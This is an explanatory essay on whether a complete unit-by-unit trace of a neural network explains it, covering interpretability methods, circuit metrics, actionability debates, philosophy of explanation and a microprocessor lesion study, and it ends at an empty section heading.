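# Whether tracing an AI system unit by unit explains it, and when the trace helps people decide

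## Units, traces and three questions to ask of them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out why a trained system produces the outputs it does. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Engineers choose the general form of the calculation and the training procedure, which then sets the weights. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and record every intermediate result while the network runs. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that uses such records to try to explain how the network arrives at an output.

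A complete record may not explain anything, and even a good explanation may not help the person who has to make a decision. A developer looking for a fault needs different information from an applicant the system has rejected.

### Neurons and features

A network processes its input in steps called layers. Most descriptions focus on the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation.

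A toy loan model needs only two such units. With income and debt in thousands, unit 1 computes max(0, income − 30) and unit 2 computes max(0, debt − 10). The model approves the loan if unit 1's output exceeds unit 2's. For an applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 25, unit 1 gives 10 and unit 2 gives 15, so the model refuses the loan.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, do the same sort of arithmetic on text. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a long list of numbers and calculates which token is likely to come next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the list as a shared channel that each layer reads from and adds its results to. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks transform the information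 at a single position, and their hidden units are the model's neurons.

A list of active neurons would be easy to read if every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, but only some do. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons for curves and for dog heads in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and another neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images they generated to excite that neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which have no property in common. Such neurons, called polysemantic, make tracing hard because when one with five meanings feeds another with five, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can examine separately.

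Olah and colleagues also found that one layer of the same network had a clean car detector, and the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suspected that it saves neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reproduced it in a network small enough to draw, which had to store five input features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

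Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one feature at full strength also registers on its neighbours at about 0.31, the cosine of that angle. Rare features seldom coincide, which limits the harm, and functions like max(0, x) can filter out weak false signals. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n, so larger spaces can fit more features per dimension with little interference.

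Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but it is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

Many researchers responded by changing the unit. A feature, in their usage, is a pattern across many neurons, or geometrically a direction in the space of activations. The usual way to find features is to train a second model, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

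$$x = b + \sum_i f_i v_i + \varepsilon$$

Here each v is a direction in the dictionary, f is how strongly it is present, b is a constant and ε is whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied this to Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the error term accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. A description in features is therefore incomplete unless it includes the error term, as theirs did. On a test of subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. Human raters also found the features easier to interpret than neurons. Whether features give smaller circuits is now in dispute, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neuron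 circuits just as small.

### Ablation, steering and circuits

A list of activations shows which units were active, but an active unit may not have affected the output. To find out whether it did, researchers can intervene by ablating the unit, which means switching it off or fixing it at its average value, and then running the network again. A unit-level trace records which units causally contributed to an output and how they influenced one another. For large networks, researchers usually estimate these effects mathematically, because running the network separately for each unit would take too long.

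The choice of replacement value can reverse the conclusion. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that zero is arbitrary, because later parts of a network may rely on a unit's usual level, and they prefer averages. In the loan model, setting unit 2 to zero makes the comparison 10 against 0, so the applicant gets the loan and debt looks decisive. If the average applicant scores 12 on unit 2, using that average makes the comparison 10 against 12, and the applicant is still refused.

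Steering changes a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output, for instance by adding a feature's direction to the list of numbers at each token. Setting unit 1's value to 16 would get our applicant the loan with no change in income. A successful intervention shows that the direction can change the output, but Barez and colleagues caution that it does not show that the model represents the concept only there.

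A circuit is a small set of units and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They used attention heads as their units and identified 26. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others suppress attention to that name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

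Two scores are in common use for testing such a claim. Both rest on a measure m of performance, such as the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. In the form that Marks and colleagues gave them, with M for the whole model, C for the circuit, M∖C for everything outside it and ∅ for the model with every unit ablated, they are:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{Circuit completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

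Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains when researchers ablate everything except the circuit, and its ideal value is 1. Circuit completeness measures how much remains when they ablate only the circuit, and its ideal value is 0.

Suppose the whole model scores 5 and the fully ablated model scores 1. A circuit that scores 4.6 on its own has a faithfulness of (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. If the model still scores 4.2 without the circuit, circuit completeness is (4.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.8, which is bad because it means that something the researchers have not found can also do most of the task.

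Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary model that runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which is enough for the task. A description of just one is perfectly faithful but misses half of the mechanism. GPT-2 small has a messier form of this redundancy. When they ablated all the heads that copy the name, performance fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Their final circuit, which includes the backups, reached 87% of the model's margin. They then tested completeness more strictly by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model and comparing the margins that remained. For some sets of heads, the two margins differed by as much as 3.09, compared with the model's original margin of 3.56.

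Such results are still normal. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), 79 attention heads alone keep about 60% of the model's margin, and an enlarged set of 189 does better than the intact model. A circuit can do this if it leaves out components that push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues had already found such heads in GPT-2 small.

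Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for the share of a behaviour that the identified parts account for, so a high score is good. Neither usage means that a description is exhaustive, which would require it to include every unit and connection.

### One refusal, three questions

Returning to the refused loan, we can ask whether the description is exhaustive, whether it explains the refusal, and whether it helps anyone decide what to do.

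The trace is certainly exhaustive. It includes the income of 40, the debt of 25, the thresholds of 30 and 10, the activations of 10 and 15, and one comparison, and nothing else happened inside the model.

Whether that list explains the refusal depends on what an explanation has to do, and philosophers disagree about how much detail one should include. One plausible explanation is that each thousand of debt above 10 cancels a thousand of income above 30, which the list does not state. With two neurons, a reader can quickly work this out from the list. With thousands of units, somebody has to choose what to leave out, and the omissions reduce accuracy. Marks and colleagues faced this problem when they wanted to label every part of one circuit by hand. The circuit handles phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", which needs "does" and not "do". To keep the work manageable, they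 raised the threshold for inclusion until 86 nodes remained. The resulting circuit makes sense as an algorithm, but its faithfulness is 0.21. One pathway detects the number of the subject and promotes matching verbs, and another carries the number past the end of the inserted clause.

The applicant needs to know only that debt below 20, or income above 45, would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different, and it is enough for someone deciding whether to pay off a debt before applying again.

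The advice to the applicant is a poor guide to the model, though. A second model that approves every loan where income exceeds debt by more than 20 would refuse the same applicant, and the same two pieces of advice would be correct. But the two models disagree about someone with an income of 25 and debts of 2. The second model approves the loan because the difference is 23. The original model refuses it because both units give 0, and 0 does not exceed 0. An auditor checking how a bank treats people on low incomes has to know which model the bank runs, and the advice can't settle that because it fits both.

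The faithfulness score doesn't help here either, because it measures a circuit's performance and involves no reader. Barez and colleagues therefore treat human interpretability as a separate dimension with its own tests. One test measures the difference an explanation makes to how often people correctly predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. Another measures the difference it makes to how often people repair the model's errors.

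### Who can act on a finding

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose that interpretability work should be judged by what it enables people to do. They call such work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions whose purpose lies outside interpretability. Insights may be findings about how a model processes its inputs, explanations of a mechanism, or methods that clarify behaviour. Actions are decisions that people take in response and would not have taken otherwise, so an explanation that only confirms what a developer already planned to do does not make the work actionable.

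Orgad and colleagues rate actionability on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that it "could inform safety research" to exact instructions for implementation. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action achieves something. Work can be concrete but have little validation, as when researchers describe a way to check a scientific model so that its users can trust its predictions, but don't try it out. They rate the GPT-2 small circuit low on both dimensions and treat it as groundwork for others.

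An experiment by Marks and colleagues would rank high on both. They trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, and the classifier learned to rely on gender. On balanced data it got the profession right 61.9% of the time. A person then reviewed the features in the classifier's circuit and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to the task. Accuracy rose to 88.5% overall, and in the worst-served group it rose from 24.4% to 76.0%.

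Different people can act on different outputs, which Orgad and colleagues set out as follows:

| Audience | Example of an action | Output they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; methods for changing behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in a particular application | Explanations of the model's errors |
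| Domain experts and practitioners | Check the reasoning; refine their workflow | Explanations in terms of their own field |
| End users | Trust or override an output; adjust their own behaviour | A high-level reason in human terms; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

The loan trace would help the developer in the top row, who can move a threshold. The refused applicant can't use it until someone translates it into what they could change to get a different outcome. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge an older line of research on that translation. Their own notion is wider and includes improvements to the model.

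It also includes a test that much existing work might fail. They want interpretability techniques compared with ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), not only with each other. If a well-worded instruction changes a model's behaviour as effectively as steering does, the internal finding has added nothing for that purpose. They cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

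Not everyone accepts this standard. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) uses the history of Venetian glassmaking to respond to Neel Nanda's call for a "pragmatic" interpretability. Orgad and colleagues summarise the objection as saying that research should follow curiosity because nobody yet knows which techniques will permit useful action. A reader who commented on Nanda's post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will change the world, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done it. The post does leave room for exploratory projects, provided that researchers validate the results on a concrete task.

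Orgad and colleagues reply that they do not disagree. They claim that the field will have more impact if it keeps track of actionability, but they do not ask every project to deliver it at once. They add that a demonstrated application is also evidence about the finding itself, since an intervention based on an artefact of the analysis is unlikely to work. The second point seems stronger to me because it applies even to someone who cares only about understanding.

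Orgad and colleagues complain that publication standards do not require actionability. Despite the concession, a criterion that reviewers apply to single papers will count against exploratory ones, whether or not anyone intends it to. One of Orgad and colleagues' own success stories is the discovery of induction heads, which let a model continue a sequence that has already occurred in its text. Researchers discovered them by closely studying small transformers, and Orgad and colleagues credit the discovery with directly influencing the design of Mamba, a later type of language model. It is hard to see what concrete action a reviewer could have asked for when the heads were new.

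## A square peg and a round hole: whether more detail explains more

Philosophers were debating how much detail an explanation needs decades before anyone traced a neural network. One of their standard examples comes from Putnam (1973), *Reductionism and the nature of psychology*. In it, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked reductionism, the doctrine that the laws of psychology and sociology reduce to those of biology and chemistry, and ultimately to those of particle physics. He thought that a description of every particle in a thing could let us predict its behaviour without explaining it, and he illustrated this with a peg and a board.

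### The peg and its particles

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, describes a board with a round hole 1 inch across and a square hole 1 inch on each side. A cubic peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one, and the question is why.

The geometric explanation is short. The peg is slightly narrower than the square hole, but its diagonal is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, which is too wide for the round one. Neither the peg nor the board bends. The same reasoning applies to any rigid cube with sides between about 0.71 inches and 1 inch, whatever its material. Pushed in face first, it will pass through the square hole but not the round one.

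The long answer lists the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board, and the forces between them. Someone with enough computing power could work out every path the peg could take and find that some go through the square hole and none go through the round one.

Putnam accepted that this deduction would work. He denied that deducing a result is the same as explaining it, because an explanation has to bring out the relevant features of a situation, and the particle description hides them. When he returned to the example in 1975, he no longer minded whether people called the deduction a non-explanation or just a "terrible" explanation, but he still thought it was objectively bad. He thought better explanations are more general, and he quoted with approval Alan Garfinkel's remark that a good one is "invariant under small perturbations of the assumptions". If one molecule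 moves, the particle description is no longer true of the peg, but the geometrical answer still holds.

In an early reply, *Putnam on reductionism*, Lugg suggested a way to resist Putnam's argument. We could say that whatever lets us deduce a result explains it, but that some explanations are more revealing than others. On this view, the particle story is an unrevealing explanation, and Putnam's argument is about how revealing an explanation is.

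Sober makes a similar objection more strongly. He agrees that the long answer contains more than most people want to hear, but argues that explaining too much is different from not explaining at all. Saying that the peg fits because it is green would be plainly wrong, since colour doesn't affect what fits through a hole. The particles do affect it, because together they give the peg its size and shape.

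A defender of Putnam could reply that the particles are as irrelevant as the paint. If either had been different but the dimensions the same, the peg would still have gone through one hole and not the other. Sober therefore reverses the test, keeping every particle as it is and changing the dimensions. This is impossible even in principle, because the particles fix the dimensions. On the usual logic of statements about what would have happened, developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, every claim about an impossible case is true. It is then true both that the altered peg would have behaved as before and that it would not. So the test can't show that the dimensions have a causal role that the particles lack.

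Sober also has a case in which detail clearly helps. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂. Write P for smoking, and p₁ and p₂ for the risk of lung cancer from each ingredient. A smoker's overall risk is then a weighted average:

$$p = p_1 \Pr(A_1 \mid P) + p_2 \Pr(A_2 \mid P)$$

In an example with invented figures, half of smokers inhale A₁, which carries a 30% risk of cancer, and the other half inhale A₂, which carries a 10% risk. If we know only that a woman smoked, her risk is 20%, but if we also know that she inhaled A₁, it is 30%. The two ingredients might also cause different tumours that respond to different treatments. An oncologist who followed Putnam's advice and ignored the chemistry would estimate her risk less accurately and might choose a worse treatment.

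Sober concludes that the choice between breadth and depth is a matter of taste. If two board-and-peg pairs differ in their molecules, one person will want the geometry they share and another will want to know how they differ, and science has room for both. He allows that unity counts as evidence when we are deciding which theory to believe. But in Putnam's example we already accept both explanations and are only choosing which to give.

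His own example, though, suggests a firmer basis than taste for including a detail. The ingredient belongs in the explanation of the cancer because replacing A₁ with A₂ would change the risk. Replacing a pine peg with an oak one of the same size would not change which hole it fits. Sober is right that detail does not stop an account from explaining, and Putnam is right that much of the detail in the long answer contributes nothing, but they leave open how to tell which details count.

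### Mechanisms, interventions and questions

Many philosophers of biology would look for a mechanism. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines one as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. At a synapse, for instance, the entities include vesicles and receptors, and the activities include releasing and binding. Each part may contain a further mechanism, and the paper observes that descriptions "bottom out" at whatever level a field takes as basic.

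A complete neuron-by-neuron trace meets much of this definition. The neurons are entities, multiplying and adding are activities, and the connections organise them. But the trace doesn't show regularity, because it records only one occasion, and a mechanism works the same way again and again.

Mechanists disagree about what sort of thing an explanation is. On the ontic view, which Wesley Salmon named in 1984 and Carl Craver has since defended, the explanation of an event is the set of facts in the world that produced it, and it would exist even if nobody ever described it. A text or diagram conveys the explanation to the extent that it gets those facts right. On the epistemic view, explaining is something people do to understand. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation: A Mechanist Alternative*, stress that mechanisms in nature explain nothing by themselves, since a scientist has to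 represent and reason about them.

On the ontic view, an accurate trace contains the explanation, perhaps along with much that is irrelevant. People who hold the epistemic view think a trace doesn't explain anything until someone can follow it. The dispute is partly about the word "explain", because both sides want descriptions that are true and people can use. They still disagree about what is at fault when an expert studies a correct trace for a month and learns nothing from it.

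James Woodward's interventionism offers a more practical test. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he holds roughly that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where the intervention affects Y only through X. On this view, an explanation shows how the outcome depends on its causes, so we can work out what would have happened if things had been different. The geometrical answer lets us work out that a cubical peg with 0.7-inch sides would pass through both holes and that one with 1.1-inch sides would pass through neither.

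Ablation and steering are interventions in this sense, so much research on neural networks already follows Woodward's standard. By that standard, a list of activations alone is a poor explanation. From the numbers 10 and 15 in the toy loan model, we can't work out what would have happened to an applicant with smaller debts. If we also have the weights, we can calculate the answer for any applicant, but only one at a time, and we still have to find the general pattern of dependence ourselves.

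Backups complicate such tests. Sober describes a case in which Holmes and Watson shoot Moriarty at the same moment. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred, neither of them caused his death, because he would have died from the other's shot. Wang and colleagues found a related problem with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Under Woodward's approach, a researcher can hold the backups at their original values while changing the heads under study, but only if they know the backups exist.

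In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo requires a cause to be proportional to its effect, which means that it contains enough detail to make the difference and no more. He imagines a pigeon trained to peck at red things, which sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The scarlet was sufficient, but the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too, so the redness is the better candidate for the cause. "It was coloured" would be too vague, because the pigeon ignores blue.

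In the loan model, "debts of 25" is too specific a cause of the refusal, because debts of 24 would also have led to refusal. With the income fixed, the proportional cause is debts of 20 or more. An exhaustive trace is not proportional, because it records every activation to the last decimal place whether or not the decimals affect the result. Proportionality also explains why Putnam and Sober reach different conclusions, because the exact wood is excess detail in Putnam's example, but the carcinogen may not be in Sober's.

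To apply this requirement, however, somebody has to decide which alternatives are worth considering. If the trainers only ever show the pigeon scarlet cards and blue cards, "scarlet" picks out the difference as well as "red" does.

On pragmatic accounts, what counts as an explanation depends on the question being asked. Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which has a topic, a set of contrasting alternatives and a standard of relevance. The last two depend on context. Geometry explains why the peg went through the square hole rather than the round one, while the forces between the peg's particles explain why it stayed in one piece rather than crumbling. Putnam himself allowed that we can deduce the peg's rigidity from its structure.

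On this account, whether a trace is a good explanation therefore depends on the question. It answers an engineer who wants to know why unit 2 produced 15 rather than 14, but not an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her and accepted her neighbour. But Kitcher and Salmon (1987) argued in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* that unless we restrict what may count as relevant, any fact can explain any other. Even a pragmatist therefore needs some test like Woodward's to rule out the green paint.

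### The mechanists' dispute over detail

Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, argue that mechanistic explanation often works by leaving out what the parts are like to show how they are connected. Critics had often taken mechanists to believe that a model explains more as it gains detail, which would make the exhaustive trace the ideal. One of Levy and Bechtel's examples is the feedforward loop found in gene networks. Gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z responds only when the products of both X and Y are present. Y's product takes time to build up, so Z responds to a long burst of activity in X but not to a brief one. Any system with this wiring and this delay will filter out short signals, whichever proteins it uses. A full chemical description would be true of one organism and make this general point harder to see.

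Craver and Kaplan (2020), in *Are More Details Better?*, reply that mechanists never held the view that critics attribute to them. They hold that an explanation improves when it gains *relevant* detail. Like van Fraassen, they define relevance by a contrast, so an explanation always addresses why one outcome occurred rather than another. A complete explanation includes all and only the factors that make a difference to that contrast. Craver usually counts a part of a mechanism as relevant if changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part.

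This would shorten an account of the peg a lot, but it may shorten an account of a large network much less. If thousands of neurons each shift the probability of the next word by a tiny amount, all of them are relevant to the exact probability, and an account that keeps every relevant neuron will be almost as long as the trace. Researchers can shorten it by asking a coarser question, such as why the model chose one word over another, or by ignoring effects below some threshold. Marks and colleagues used a threshold for the circuit they labelled by hand, but nothing about the network determined where they had to set it.

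Laura Franklin-Hall had already made a general complaint of this kind in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016). On her reconstruction, mechanists require a model to represent causes, divide the system into the proper parts, and describe it at the right level. She argues that they have not said in enough detail what makes parts proper or a level right, so their account cannot distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

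The charge seems to me more serious for neural networks than for cells. A biologist can usually start from parts with visible boundaries, such as membranes. In a network, the visible parts are attention heads and neurons, many of which are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can also divide the same activations into features, and either division may pass an ablation test. Craver and Kaplan's reply helps researchers pick the relevant parts from a list, but it helps less with drawing up the list.

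### Applying the standards to neural networks

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) apply the mechanists' approach to AI. They complain that research on explainable AI mostly proceeds by "divide and conquer", matching a particular method to a particular user and situation. Such methods can show a rejected applicant what to change, but not how the system works as a whole or how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Kästner and Crook want researchers to study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by breaking its behaviour into functions, locating the parts that perform them, and testing the result by experiment.

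Their main example is the set of curve detectors that Olah and his colleagues found in InceptionV1. The circuit spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Simple edge filters combine into rough lines, the rough lines into lines and early curves, and those into curves. The researchers also used artificial images that varied in colour and fill to rule out a rival hypothesis, that the neurons responded to particular curved objects.

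Then one of them used the description to set the weights of a new network by hand, and the network responded to images much as InceptionV1 did. This tested whether the description had kept what mattered. Copying the original 50,000 weights would also have reproduced the behaviour, but it wouldn't have shown whether anyone understood the network.

So Kästner and Crook think a complete trace is neither necessary nor enough to explain an AI system. They agree that nobody could inspect the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, an early large language model, one by one, but say nobody has to. Researchers look for patterns, which may involve many parameters and recur across the network, and in some cases a fairly abstract description is enough. The goal is to understand the network's functional organisation, which researchers would still have to work out from a list of neurons.

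Still, some of the patterns they value are small. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label would have shown what influenced the answer, but not why the written word had more influence than the fruit. Researchers found individual neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. A trace of CLIP's response to the apple would have included those neurons without distinguishing them from all the others.

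Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more formal. They propose four conditions for a valid explanation in the field:

- It is model-level, which means that it concerns the network and not the software around it.
- It is ontic, which means that it refers to things that really exist in the model. If someone says that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off the desk, the story has a causal chain but fails this condition.
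- It is causal-mechanistic, so it follows an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten" names something real but gives no steps.
- It is falsifiable, so it makes predictions that a test could contradict.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "ontic" in a weaker sense than Craver does. They require an explanation to mention real things, but they do not claim that the explanation is itself a thing in the world.

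A complete trace meets all four conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives output y for input x. Putnam similarly said that one could deduce the path of the peg from the particles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with him that such a deduction is usually not a *good* explanation.

Lugg's reply to Putnam helps show how the model-level condition limits an explanation. Lugg pointed out that we cannot deduce the pressure of a gas from its molecules alone, because the pressure also depends on the container. The network in a chatbot or AI agent likewise sits inside other software, which chooses among its suggested words, runs tools or passes messages between several models. A trace of every neuron covers the whole network but not this software, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining the network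 may not be enough to explain what the whole system does.

To say what a good explanation has beyond validity, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect "explanatory virtues" from Bayesian statistics, from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, from the physicist David Deutsch and from Carl Hempel's work on laws. They then assess the trace:

| Virtue | Meaning | Verdict on a complete trace |
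|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the observed data probable | Has it |
| Precision | It makes narrow, risky predictions | Has it |
| Falsifiability | A test could contradict it | Has it |
| Consistency | It contains no contradiction | Has it |
| Co-explanation and unification | It accounts for several observations together | Lacks it: each input gets separate treatment |
| Simplicity | It is short or uncomplicated | Lacks it: nothing compresses the weights |
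| Fruitfulness | It succeeds on data that its authors had not seen | Lacks it: no novel predictions |
| Being hard to vary | Small edits would make it worse | Lacks it: small changes to one weight seldom matter |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles | Lacks it |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria, and they single out simplicity as the one the trace fails. By their criteria, the most promising method is compact proofs, which turns an explanation into a guaranteed lower bound on a model's accuracy.

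Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most of the virtues mathematical definitions. They measure how hard an explanation E is to vary by the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity, and E counts as hard to vary if no small edit raises that number. A trace fails because someone could round a weight from 0.31742 to 0.32, lose almost no accuracy and have a shorter description. Their formula for co-explanation compares the probability that E gives to all the observations together with the product of the probabilities it gives to each one:

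$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Suppose that, under theory E, a bank is equally likely to be strict or lenient today, and a strict bank refuses two middling applicants whom a lenient one would accept. Each refusal has a probability of 1/2. The probability of both is also 1/2, because a strict bank refuses both applicants. Dividing this by the product of the separate probabilities, 1/4, gives a ratio of 2, so E gains one bit for linking the two cases.

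A complete trace gives each output a probability of 1, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, which fits the verdict in the table. But the rule that each thousand of debt above 10 cancels a thousand of income above 30 also scores 0 where both amounts are above those thresholds, because it predicts every decision there with certainty. The formula therefore can't distinguish a set of traces from the rule that unites them. We have to use simplicity to distinguish them, because each new applicant adds a trace but doesn't lengthen the rule.

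Simplicity is hard to define too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures: the number of entities, the length of the description in bits, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it. They say that the right measure for neural networks is an open question. The choice affects which units look best. An account in terms of features may have fewer entities than one in terms of neurons, but specifying which neurons make up each feature adds bits to the description.

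A deeper difficulty is that Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the virtues as signs that an explanation is true, and a trace is already true in every detail. Nobody who rejects a trace as an explanation doubts its accuracy, so its length can't be used as evidence that it is false. Sober distinguishes choosing what to believe from choosing which accepted facts to cite. Here the choice is of the second kind, which suggests that the objection to a trace has to come from what a reader can do with it.

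Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede in their more philosophical paper that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's starting concepts and expectations, and on what the interpreter wants to do. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system, for example, needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. Their position therefore combines the two views that divide mechanists, since they hold that an explanation's validity depends on the network but its quality depends partly on the interpreter.

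Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and reject the search for one correct way to divide a network into parts. In biology, a neuron's firing can be a single step in one mechanism and the result of another, the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more mechanistic than the other. They would judge a division by how well it helps people understand causes, predict and intervene for a given purpose. A complete neuron-level trace would be a legitimate description at one level, but not inherently better than a description in terms of features or circuits. It would also need evidence about behaviour, because a part's role depends on what it contributes to the whole.

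This is hard to reconcile with another claim by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, that a network which generalises well contains a single "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They argue that the network's success on new data would be a miracle if those structures matched nothing in the world, and that it would also be a miracle if a researcher's explanation predicted the activations at every layer but was far from the truth. The argument gives some reason to trust a successful explanation, but much less reason to think that only one could succeed. *Evaluating Explanations* itself opens with two teams whose accounts of the same model contradict each other.

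Williams and colleagues also distinguish two things that researchers call a "feature". The vehicle is the neuron or direction inside the network that carries information, and the content is what that information is about, such as a curve or a bridge. A trace lists vehicles and their effects on one another. To learn that a neuron stands for curves, someone has to compare its activity with the input images and with how the rest of the network responds.

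People can label what part of a model represents only if they have, or can form, a concept for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that a model might rely on "alien concepts" that humans could never grasp. If it used many of them, even an exhaustive trace with the right divisions would not help readers understand the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, without argument, that such concepts are few or unimportant. Kästner and Crook are more confident, because scientists have often invented concepts for unfamiliar things, and the curve-detector team borrowed the idea of recurring "motifs" from systems biology. But the curve detectors are weak evidence here, since the researchers knew what a curve was before they studied the network.

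## A microprocessor with every transistor in view

Researchers who study a trained network usually have no correct answer to compare theirs with, so they can't tell how much their methods miss. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a machine that people had designed. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, to see whether these methods would recover its design.

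An earlier team had stripped the packaging from several chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon and mapped the connections among 3,510 transistors. They inferred another 1,018, which hold wires at a default voltage, from the layout. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and engineers know exactly how it responds to its inputs. The map was therefore enough to build a simulator that runs Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator records the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, without noise, at about 1.5 gigabytes a second, and neuroscientists have nothing comparable for any brain.

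### Breaking transistors one at a time

Neuroscientists often study a brain region by disabling it and seeing what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the chip. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on, started each game, and checked whether the chip drew the first frame.

| Result of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 |
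| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs still belongs to some small general-purpose circuit, such as one that adds numbers. The chip came out in 1975 and the game in 1981, so nobody can have put the transistor there for the game. Suppose it helps carry a 1 from one column of a sum to the next, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs this carry before its first frame. Breaking the transistor would then stop only Donkey Kong from starting. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading, because a fourth game might need the same carry, and Space Invaders might need it a minute later.

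The experiment supports a causal claim, since Donkey Kong won't start with that transistor stuck on. But the transistor's job can't be inferred from the list of games that need it, because that list depends on which games the researchers tried. Jonas and Kording thought lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Custom code might make a chip do this, but nobody can do the equivalent with an animal, so they kept to the games.

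### Wiring, tuning and correlations

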